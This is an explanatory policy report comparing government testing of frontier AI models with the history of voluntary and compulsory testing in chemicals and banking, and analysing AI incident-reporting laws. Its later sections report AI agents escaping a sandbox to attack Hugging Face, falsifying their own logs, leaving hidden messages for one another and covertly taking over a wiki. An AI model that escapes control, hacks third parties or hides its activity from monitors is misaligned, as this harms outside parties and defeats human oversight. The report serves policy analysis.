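Fear of compulsion probably mattered most in the summer of 2026. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its newest models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. DW reports that the government had asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the step short-term and said it was the best path to a wider release. When the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside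 the testers, and computing power for government research. These commitments were voluntary, but both companies had just seen the government impose controls on a developer that displeased it.

### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office can now compel developers to cooperate with it on their general-purpose models, whereas until 2 August 2026 it could only engage with them informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's main powers as requesting information and documents, obtaining access to a model for evaluation, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines.

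The AI Act arranges these powers roughly from least to most intrusive. The AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue, then formally request documents. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, using an online connection or, if necessary, the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Refusing access or giving misleading answers can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be safe. Without that penalty, developers with something to hide would have the most to gain by refusing access.

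None of this requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model in Europe, so the Commission's questions can come after the release. The Code of Practice narrows the gap between release and scrutiny, since signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by about the time of release. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

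The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. They went to more than 30 providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to the technology news site Forkast, and covered safety and security as well as copyright and transparency. The consultancy Nemko Digital stresses in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* that such a request is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The AI Office had issued no fines by early September.

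The first one may not come for some time. The European Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as its first tool of choice, and says this did not change in August. It also has limited capacity to run difficult tests. The whole AI Office had about 125 employees in 2025, most of whom did not evaluate models, and it has turned to outside contractors for tests in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A right to inspect a model is of little use if the inspectors cannot recognise a dangerous result. Britain's institute is probably better able to do so, although it has no power to compel anyone.

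### Three bills in Congress

Three major proposals in the US Congress would replace the voluntary American system, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

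Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Without a clear standard for dangerous models, the regulator could, like the Commerce Department in June, have the power to stop a model but no agreed test for when to do so.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer that was slow with its paperwork would delay its own launch. Under the EU system, delay helps the developer because the model is already on sale. But slow or overcautious officials could hold up safe models, including ones that help defenders find software flaws. An approval system would also need many more skilled testers than CAISI can afford on $10 million a year. Regulators of chemicals and banks have faced similar trade-offs with compulsory testing.

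The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model during training and internal use. A test just before release would come too late to prevent an accident inside the company. The draft would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in a field where companies release new flagship models every few months.

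### Which powers apply to which developers

Voluntary arrangements have worked fairly well for getting models tested, at least at the leading American developers. They have not given governments a right to see a model, and they have delayed a release only when the government already seemed willing to use force.

| Arrangement | Running tests | Compelling access | Blocking release |
|---|---|---|---|
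| CAISI agreements | Yes, with five developers by May 2026 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, with developers that agree | No | No |
| June 2026 order | Yes, for closed models that developers submit | No | No |
| US export controls | No | No | Used against Anthropic, on a disputed legal basis |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
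| Chinese rules on public AI services | Yes, mostly of content | Yes | Yes |

China has required a security assessment for many public AI services since 2023. Under the technical standard that developers use, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The questions mostly cover political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. China therefore has more power to block AI services than the United States or the EU, but uses it mainly against dangers other than biological weapons and cyberattacks.

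No Chinese developer had a testing agreement with CAISI by May 2026. CAISI can still test Chinese models whose weights are published, by downloading them and running them on its own computers. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for comparable American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation for these tests, but by then anyone could download the model.

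The EU AI Act covers Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, and its open-source exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's highest category. Enforcement will be harder against a company with no European office and little European revenue. Withdrawing an open model from the market would also do little about copies people had already downloaded.

A useful test of an open model has to happen before release. The US framework excludes open models, and sources told Axios that it explicitly avoids restricting them once they are public. After the June order, Anthropic tested models including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit. It remained available throughout the 18 days that the US government kept Fable 5 under export controls.

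## Voluntary and compulsory testing in chemicals and banking

Governments began testing frontier AI models only a few years ago, so there is little evidence of how well voluntary testing works over time. Regulators of chemicals and banks have much longer records. In both industries, regulators first asked companies to cooperate, and a law later required them to, either in the same country or in another.

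### The High Production Volume Challenge

In 1997 the advocacy group Environmental Defense looked for public safety data on the chemicals that American industry used in the largest amounts. For more than 70% of them, it found too little for even a basic hazard assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then found in its own study that only 7% had a full set of basic test results and 43% had none. It repeats these figures in *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2011). The EPA, Environmental Defense and the trade association that ran Responsible Care designed a voluntary programme to fill the gap, the High Production Volume Challenge, and launched it in 1998. It covered 2,782 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year.

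A company could "sponsor" a chemical, which meant publishing what it already knew about the hazards and paying to fill any gaps. The data included short-term poisoning, effects on reproduction, harm to fish and how the chemical breaks down in the environment. The sponsor first published a test plan, and the EPA and the public had 120 days to comment on it. Final data were due by the end of 2004. The EPA said it would compel tests of any chemical that nobody sponsored.

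Companies readily sponsored chemicals but were slow to submit the data. Richard Denison, a scientist at Environmental Defense, reported the results as of July 2007 in *High Hopes, Low Marks* (Denison 2007). Companies had sponsored 1,899 (88%) of the 2,164 chemicals that were neither exempt nor being handled by governments, leaving 265 "orphans" without a sponsor. But two and a half years after the deadline, only 51% of the sponsored chemicals had final data, and a fifth lacked even a first submission.

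Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required items. They filled more than half from existing studies, many of them unpublished, and estimated most of the rest from computer models or from results for similar chemicals. Denison thought sponsors relied too heavily on these substitutes. His group or the EPA had asked for more testing or more information on 83% of the plans they reviewed. In *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals Challenge Program* (2012), Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, who worked for an animal rights group, saw the same substitutes as the programme's main achievement. They estimated that the programme used about 127,000 animals, compared with 3.5 million for a full set of separate tests.

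Whichever view is right, the EPA could not settle the matter because it could only advise. Bishop and colleagues found that the agency recommended 154 tests beyond those in the sponsors' plans, and the sponsors declined 79 of them. The sponsors also carried out 12 of the 49 tests the agency had called unnecessary. The Challenge was therefore good at getting companies to release existing studies, which cost them little, but much weaker at getting them to do new work.

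Environmental Defense also wrote to 202 of the companies behind the orphans to ask why they had stayed out, and 92 never replied (Denison 2004, *Orphan Chemicals in the HPV Challenge*). Koppers Industries, with 13 likely orphans, and United States Steel, with 10, were among those that did not reply. Makers of chemicals derived from coal were especially likely to be missing. Many of the companies on Denison's list had sponsored other chemicals, so they were deciding chemical by chemical rather than refusing on principle.

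### What compulsory test rules added

The EPA's threat to compel testing was weak. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, before requiring tests, the agency usually had to show that companies produced a chemical in substantial quantities, that many people or much of the environment might be exposed to it, that existing data were inadequate and that only testing could supply the missing data. It often had to issue separate reporting rules just to find out who was exposed.

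The EPA proposed its first test rule for orphans in December 2000, covering 37 chemicals. When it finished the rule in March 2006, it could justify testing only 17, and it later dropped one of those. Denison's *A near-sisyphusian task* reports that the second rule, issued in January 2011, covered 19 chemicals, five of them already in the first. The EPA proposed the third rule for 29 chemicals but kept only 15 in the final version of October 2011, mostly because new information showed that production, exposure or release had fallen too low for the others to qualify.

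In 13 years, the agency ordered tests on about 45 chemicals, while the voluntary programme had final data on 959 by 2007. *Chemical Regulation*, testimony from GAO, Congress's investigative agency, reports that a test rule could take three to five years to complete and that companies then needed at least two more years to do the tests.

The voluntary scheme did better than the mandate, but Congress had made the mandate very hard to use. That difficulty also helps explain the orphans. By mid-2007 the EPA had ordered tests on 16 of the 265, so a company that stayed out had faced about a 6% risk of being ordered to test. This means p in the compliance condition was very small. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that the EPA could order tests without writing a full rule each time.

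### REACH and the quality of compulsory data

Since 2007, the European Union's REACH regulation has required anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Deadlines for chemicals already on the market ran until 2018. The company must pay a fee as well as the cost of the data needed for registration, and it may not sell a chemical it has failed to register.

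Participation was much greater than in the American programme. Companies had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers on over 21,000 substances by the time the European Commission (2019) reviewed the system. Many of these substances were sold in amounts far too small to qualify for the High Production Volume Challenge.

Many of the dossiers were poor. When a dossier arrives, ECHA checks that it is complete, which roughly means that every required field has an entry. ECHA then gives it a registration number, and the company can sell the chemical. ECHA judges the quality of the entries in a later compliance check, which the law originally required for only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band.

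Estimates of the failure rate depend on which dossiers somebody looked at and what counted as a failure:

- The European Commission put the share of checked dossiers that fell short at about a third.
- ECHA asked for more information in 151 of the 222 cases it assessed in 2017, or 68%, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Most of these involved substances of potential concern, so the figure is probably too high for dossiers in general.
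- German government scientists screened 1,814 dossiers for the chemicals sold in the largest volumes and found deficiencies in 58%, as BMUV's *REACH Compliance* reports. Most of the deficient dossiers had problems with only one or two items. After a later phase of the project, EVISA (2018) reported that 32% broke the law, 31% complied and the rest needed more investigation.
- For chemicals sold in medium volumes, Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020) counted individual items instead of whole dossiers. At least 24% of them failed.

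Even the lowest of these figures is high for a legal duty. Companies risked little by submitting a bad dossier, because a check was unlikely and the chemical normally stayed on sale while ECHA asked for more information. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share of dossiers ECHA must check from 5% to 20%.

Companies responded much better once ECHA had examined a dossier and told them exactly what was missing. In a presentation on its first decade of checks, ECHA counted 1,442 completed evaluations, of which 1,235, or 86%, ended with the company supplying compliant information. The requirement to submit data produced a very large database of uneven quality, and ECHA's specific orders then corrected parts of it. That work is still going on. ECHA's latest five-year report again lists poor data and late updates among the obstacles to managing chemicals, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights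 shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

### Investment banks that could leave

In the early 2000s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the brokerage businesses of the big Wall Street investment banks, but nobody had clear legal authority over the parent companies. The EU was preparing to supervise the European operations of financial groups that had no adequate supervisor at home. In 2004 the SEC offered to supervise the parent companies through the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, and Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

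The banks had good reasons to accept SEC supervision. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* notes that this supervision let their European operations avoid oversight by the EU. The banks could also use their own risk models to work out how much capital their brokerages needed, which generally lowered the amount.

In return, the SEC could examine the whole group. Each bank regularly reported its capital, calculated by a method similar to the Basel standards, and had to notify the SEC if it fell below 10% of risk-weighted assets. It also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without new unsecured loans. The banks paid for their own reporting and the SEC paid for its staff. If the SEC was dissatisfied with what it found, it could press for changes or demand more capital, but a bank could leave the programme.

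Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008, when lenders refused to renew even loans backed by collateral. The liquidity rule was based on the assumption that such loans would remain available. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the SEC's inspector general, found that the bank met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. SEC staff knew before the collapse that Bear Stearns held a heavy concentration of mortgage securities, had borrowed heavily and had weaknesses in its risk management, but they did not make it reduce those risks.

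Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme the day after the report's date. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that recent months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme and reduced its perceived mandate. By then the programme had no banks left to supervise, because Lehman had gone bankrupt, JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

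Cox's explanation was convenient for the SEC. A bank's freedom to leave may well have made officials reluctant to push it, but it doesn't explain why the liquidity rule was wrong. The SEC was also lax where it did have legal power. Brokerage firms had to file documents about risks elsewhere in their corporate groups. Nearly a third had failed to do so, and the SEC had not enforced the rule, according to beSpacific's extract from a companion report by the inspector general.

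### Countries that stayed away

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. A team of specialists visits a country, studies its banks and their supervisors, and estimates how well the financial system would withstand shocks such as a recession or a fall in house prices. The two institutions pay for the team, so the government mainly has to provide its officials' time and accept the risk of an embarrassing report.

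Any government could decline an IMF financial stability assessment, and neither the United States nor China had completed one when the global financial crisis broke out. The missing US assessment mattered most because the crisis began in the US mortgage market. In *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments Under the Financial Sector Assessment Program* (2013), the IMF concedes that the program's original design had "severe limitations as a tool".

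In September 2010 the IMF's board made assessments compulsory every five years for 25 countries and territories with systemically important financial sectors. Reuters' *IMF to conduct mandatory financial sector check-ups* (2010) reports that together they covered almost 90% of the global financial system. Three years later the IMF changed its selection method to give more weight to links between countries, which expanded the list to 29. *IMF Broadens Financial Surveillance* says that by then 24 of the original 25 had been assessed or soon would be.

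This apparent success for compulsion was partly due to the crisis. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20 countries promised that all of them would take part. The IMF published the first American assessment in July 2010, two months before the board's decision, and China's was already under way. The mandate probably matters more for later rounds, because governments can no longer skip an assessment once the last crisis has faded from memory.

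The duty is also narrow, because a government has to undergo the examination but does not have to follow the advice. The IMF (2017) says in a factsheet that countries have carried out a large share of its recommendations and that many of the reports are public, which implies that some are not.

Volunteering for an assessment did not ensure a useful warning either. Ireland had an assessment in 2000 and an update in 2006, which found that the main Irish banks had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks. Two years later, the Irish government had to guarantee those banks' debts.

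### What consent could and could not secure

The table sets the four cases beside the US bank stress tests that began in 2009.

| Scheme | What was tested | Who paid | Who could refuse | What followed a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Production Volume Challenge | Basic hazards of widely used chemicals | Sponsoring companies | Any company, unless the EPA issued a test rule | Comments from the EPA |
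| REACH | Hazards and safe use of chemicals | Registering companies | Only companies willing to give up EU sales | An order for better data, usually with the chemical still on sale |
| Consolidated Supervised Entities | Capital, cash reserves and risk controls | Banks and the SEC | Any bank, at any time | Pressure from SEC staff |
| Financial Sector Assessment Program | Stability of a country's financial system | IMF and World Bank | Any country until 2010; since then only those off the compulsory list | Recommendations |
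| US bank stress tests | Losses in a severe recession | Mainly the banks | No large bank | More capital or limits on payments to shareholders |

Voluntary testing attracted most of the participants whenever joining offered them something. Chemical companies got good publicity and a chance to head off regulation, and the investment banks avoided a European supervisor. The coal-tar producers and the United States did not volunteer. Testers also had little influence over participants once the next step became expensive. Sponsors turned down about half of the extra tests the EPA wanted.

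A mandate can get companies to take part if the authority is able to use it, which the EPA mostly was not. Getting accurate information from them is harder. REACH and the SEC's filing rule were both legally binding, yet companies left out documents or submitted defective ones until somebody checked. CAISI is in a similar position to the SEC in 2004 because developers can withdraw. The AI Office is closer to ECHA, since it has more legal power than it has staff to use.

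### Stress tests that missed the danger

Supporters of voluntary testing could object that compulsory tests also miss serious risks, and that an official pass does more harm than no test because people believe it. Bank stress tests since 2008 are good evidence for this.

In a stress test, the supervisor invents a bad scenario, with figures for things such as unemployment, house prices and share prices. Models then estimate each bank's losses and income in that scenario, and the supervisor compares the capital left at the end with a required minimum. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital against $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it lost $6 billion in the scenario, net of income, and its risk-weighted assets stayed the same, its capital ratio would fall from 10% to 4%. With a minimum of 5%, it would need another $1 billion.

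The first big American bank stress test, in spring 2009, worked well. The Federal Reserve and other regulators required the 19 largest bank holding companies to take part and published the results for each. Ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in extra capital and had six months to raise it. The Treasury was prepared to supply any capital they could not raise from investors, so the regulators could publish bad news without starting a panic. The following year, Congress required regular tests by law, and the Federal Reserve could stop a bank that failed from increasing its dividends. In 2014, for example, it rejected Citigroup's capital plan.

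Europe's supervisors did worse. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed only seven, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. The two biggest Irish banks passed, but by the end of November Ireland had agreed to an international rescue, largely because of its banks. A much tougher test the next March found that four Irish banks needed €24 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European test of July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

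The European tests went wrong mainly in their assumptions. In 2010 supervisors applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading, not to the much larger amounts they planned to keep until repayment, which were the bonds investors were worried about. Governments that would have to rescue a failing bank but had little money to do it also had reason to prefer a mild scenario.

The objection is right that official tests can be inaccurate and give false reassurance, but this is a poor argument for making them voluntary. Bear Stearns joined its programme voluntarily and also met the requirements until it collapsed. Because testing was compulsory, the Irish authorities could at least return eight months later with a harsher test that the banks could not decline.

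A compulsory test can also be too predictable. The Federal Reserve long kept many details of its stress-test models secret, partly because banks that knew them could rearrange their holdings to pass without becoming safer. In December 2024 several banking and business groups sued the Fed, arguing that the public should be able to comment on models that determine how much capital banks must hold. The US government's classified cyber benchmarks for AI involve the same trade-off between preventing gaming and allowing public scrutiny.

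Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that compulsory testing can come too late and can test for the wrong conditions. The bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Congress and the Federal Reserve had loosened the testing rules in 2018 and 2019, and the bank, with more than $200 billion in assets, was not due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the Federal Reserve's main scenario for 2022 assumed a deep recession in which short-term interest rates stayed near zero.

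## Reporting AI incidents

Even good tests before release will miss some dangers, and an accident may be the first sign of one. Incident reporting is meant to alert people outside the company who can act on the accident. The AI reporting laws had their first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI models left an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California's law had been in force for more than six months, but state officials concluded that the break-in fell below its reporting threshold. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required OpenAI to report it.

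### How a report travels

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can report it. Under SB 53, a developer's deadline runs from the day it discovers the incident, so a company that rarely looks through its test records may never have to report one. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code of Practice, signatories promise to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, social media and research papers, and to tell users and other companies where to report problems.

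The developer then decides whether the event meets the legal definition. In California, if the developer decides it does not, it does not have to explain why to the state. Developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and members of the public can also file reports through the confidential portal on the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

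A short deadline gets a warning out quickly, but the company may have to report before it knows what happened. The EU Code therefore splits the report into stages. The first report describes the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days after that.

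California requires much less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the reporting form to cover the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. A company could fill in such a form quickly without revealing how its safeguards failed.

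Neither California nor the EU collects separate reports of near misses. Signatories of the Code include data on a near miss only if it seems connected to a serious incident they are already reporting.

An authority that receives an incident report has to decide who else may see it. California exempts these reports from its public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Confidentiality makes it less risky for a company to be frank, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that a report does little good if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They also want agencies to have investigative powers, because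 officials often won't know which details they need until after a serious event.

### The laws compared

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed laws of their own.

| Instrument | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
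|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour cases, a suitable police or safety agency | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same definition | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | The state emergency management agency and attorney general; for the 24-hour cases, a suitable police or safety agency | 1 January 2028 |
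| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | For signatories |

The details for New York come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and those for Illinois from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

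Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. New York and Illinois set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but an event that falls outside the definition in California does not have to be reported in those states either. New York's new office can at least make rules, which may let it clarify doubtful cases without new legislation.

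American and European rules have very different triggers for reporting a stolen model. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, SB 53 would require a report only if the theft led to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. Under the EU Code, the theft would count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory would have five days to report it.

The day limits in the last row apply only to companies that signed the Code. Meta did not sign, so only the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" applies to it. The Act's definition of a serious incident is also vaguer than the Code's list. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), it covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't mention cyberattacks,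 which count only if they cause one of these harms. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of the terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised this.

### Who knew about the break-in, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its models, as it later acknowledged |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
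| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its own models were responsible |
| 31 July | Commission officials say they are in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 10 August | Cal OES tells a state hearing that the event did not meet the SB 53 threshold |
| October | The AI Office sends both companies requests for information |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

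Hugging Face, the victim, found the attack before OpenAI did. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack without outside help and that OpenAI traced it to its own testing only days later. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

In July, a Reuters report by Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, cited Commission officials who said that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public. The AI Office sent its October requests after judging that the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews account relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Accounts that begin with the October requests can make it seem that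 officials had to force OpenAI to disclose the facts.

The two accounts are consistent. OpenAI notified the Commission in July, when the AI Office could not yet compel answers, and supplied some documents. The office later used its new enforcement powers to demand more. It is less clear whether the July notice was a formal incident report under Article 55 or a courtesy. The word "voluntarily" suggests a courtesy, so the notice doesn't show whether the law required a report.

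### Why the break-in fell outside SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. To be reportable, an event has to fit at least one of the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in the statute.

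The first is accessing, modifying or stealing a frontier model's weights without authorisation, when this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it does not qualify.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, which requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's models did both, but the damage was far below the required scale.

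The third kind is loss of control of a frontier model. Here too the statute requires death or bodily injury, though many people would call the July events a loss of control.

Only the fourth kind requires no harm. To qualify, an incident must involve a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

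In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the deception element was met. The models had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they might merely have used every available means to finish the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local's summary, the models had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying logs is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception, but Cal OES had announced its conclusion more than two weeks before the investigation came out.

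The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure how well models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the event was arguably outside the exception. Some press accounts suggest a broader exception than the text provides. KQED, for example, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

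That leaves the increase in catastrophic risk, which they consider the hardest element to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, and breaking into one company's servers is a long way from killing more than 50 people. One could reasonably argue that the risk still rose, because a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks a stranger without being told to has shown two of the behaviours that the statute associates with catastrophe, and it might choose a more dangerous target next time. But SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as material, or what baseline to measure it against.

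Cal OES therefore reached a defensible conclusion, though the later evidence allows for others. The main problem is the definition. To decide whether a report is due, somebody has to know whether the model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown, which the state would want to learn from the report itself.

Lawmakers chose the narrow wording deliberately. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one of the amendments made to SB 53 before it passed limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. The law's whistleblower provisions still use a slightly broader definition that also counts unauthorised access to model weights that causes property damage.

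SB 53 gave the state another possible way to get the information. Large developers must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company that has not assessed a risk has no summary of it to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can reward companies for assessing less, and they recommend minimum requirements for the assessments.

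### Whether EU law required a report

The Code lists cyberattacks among the serious cybersecurity breaches that a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI signed the Code, so if it first learned of its model's involvement on 16 July, the day Hugging Face published its account, its deadline would have been 21 July.

The harder part is that OpenAI was running an internal test with a model it had not released. The think tank cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that this leaves no clear duty to report. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duties in Article 55 apply to providers of models that are already on it. (The Act makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had meant to keep its test sealed off from the outside world.)

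Bastians and Herbosch (2026) take the opposite view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which Lawfare published on 19 October. They argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The second claim is more worrying because it means the EU could have received the July report by luck.

Part of the luck was probably the mix of models. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. It had begun giving selected partners access to GPT-5.6 in June. If that release, or a later one before the attack, put GPT-5.6 Sol on the European market, OpenAI already had reporting duties for one of the models involved. If the unreleased model had carried out the same attack alone, it would be much easier to argue that the research exclusion applied. The released model may have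 played the smaller part in the July attack, since OpenAI has said that an internal research model was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

A duty that depends on whether a model has been released is badly suited to this kind of accident. Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and when testing hacking ability they may switch off safeguards that customers' versions have. The Code partly covers this period, because it applies to a model's whole life, including development before release, and its definition of use includes the company's own use. But the Code describes ways of complying with the Act, so a company could argue that it has no obligations under the Code where the Act does not apply.

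The Commission may not need to win the argument about reporting. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report whose sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act reaches that far. According to Bloomberg's report, formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

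### What companies disclosed next

OpenAI's announcement led other developers to look for similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these events either.

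Voluntary disclosure worked less well in the next case. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts over two months to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it misalignment. Reuters had established that the company's leaders had known for weeks. Fortune (2026) notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

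On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but it would not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any, because, as The Next Web points out, the agents stole nothing and caused no harm that anyone has measured.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article also notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Within a few months, OpenAI had told the Commission about one incident before publicly admitting its part in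 it, filed a formal report on a second at an undisclosed date, and filed no formal report on RubyGems.

### OpenAI's request to widen SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. OpenAI was the first major developer to seek changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

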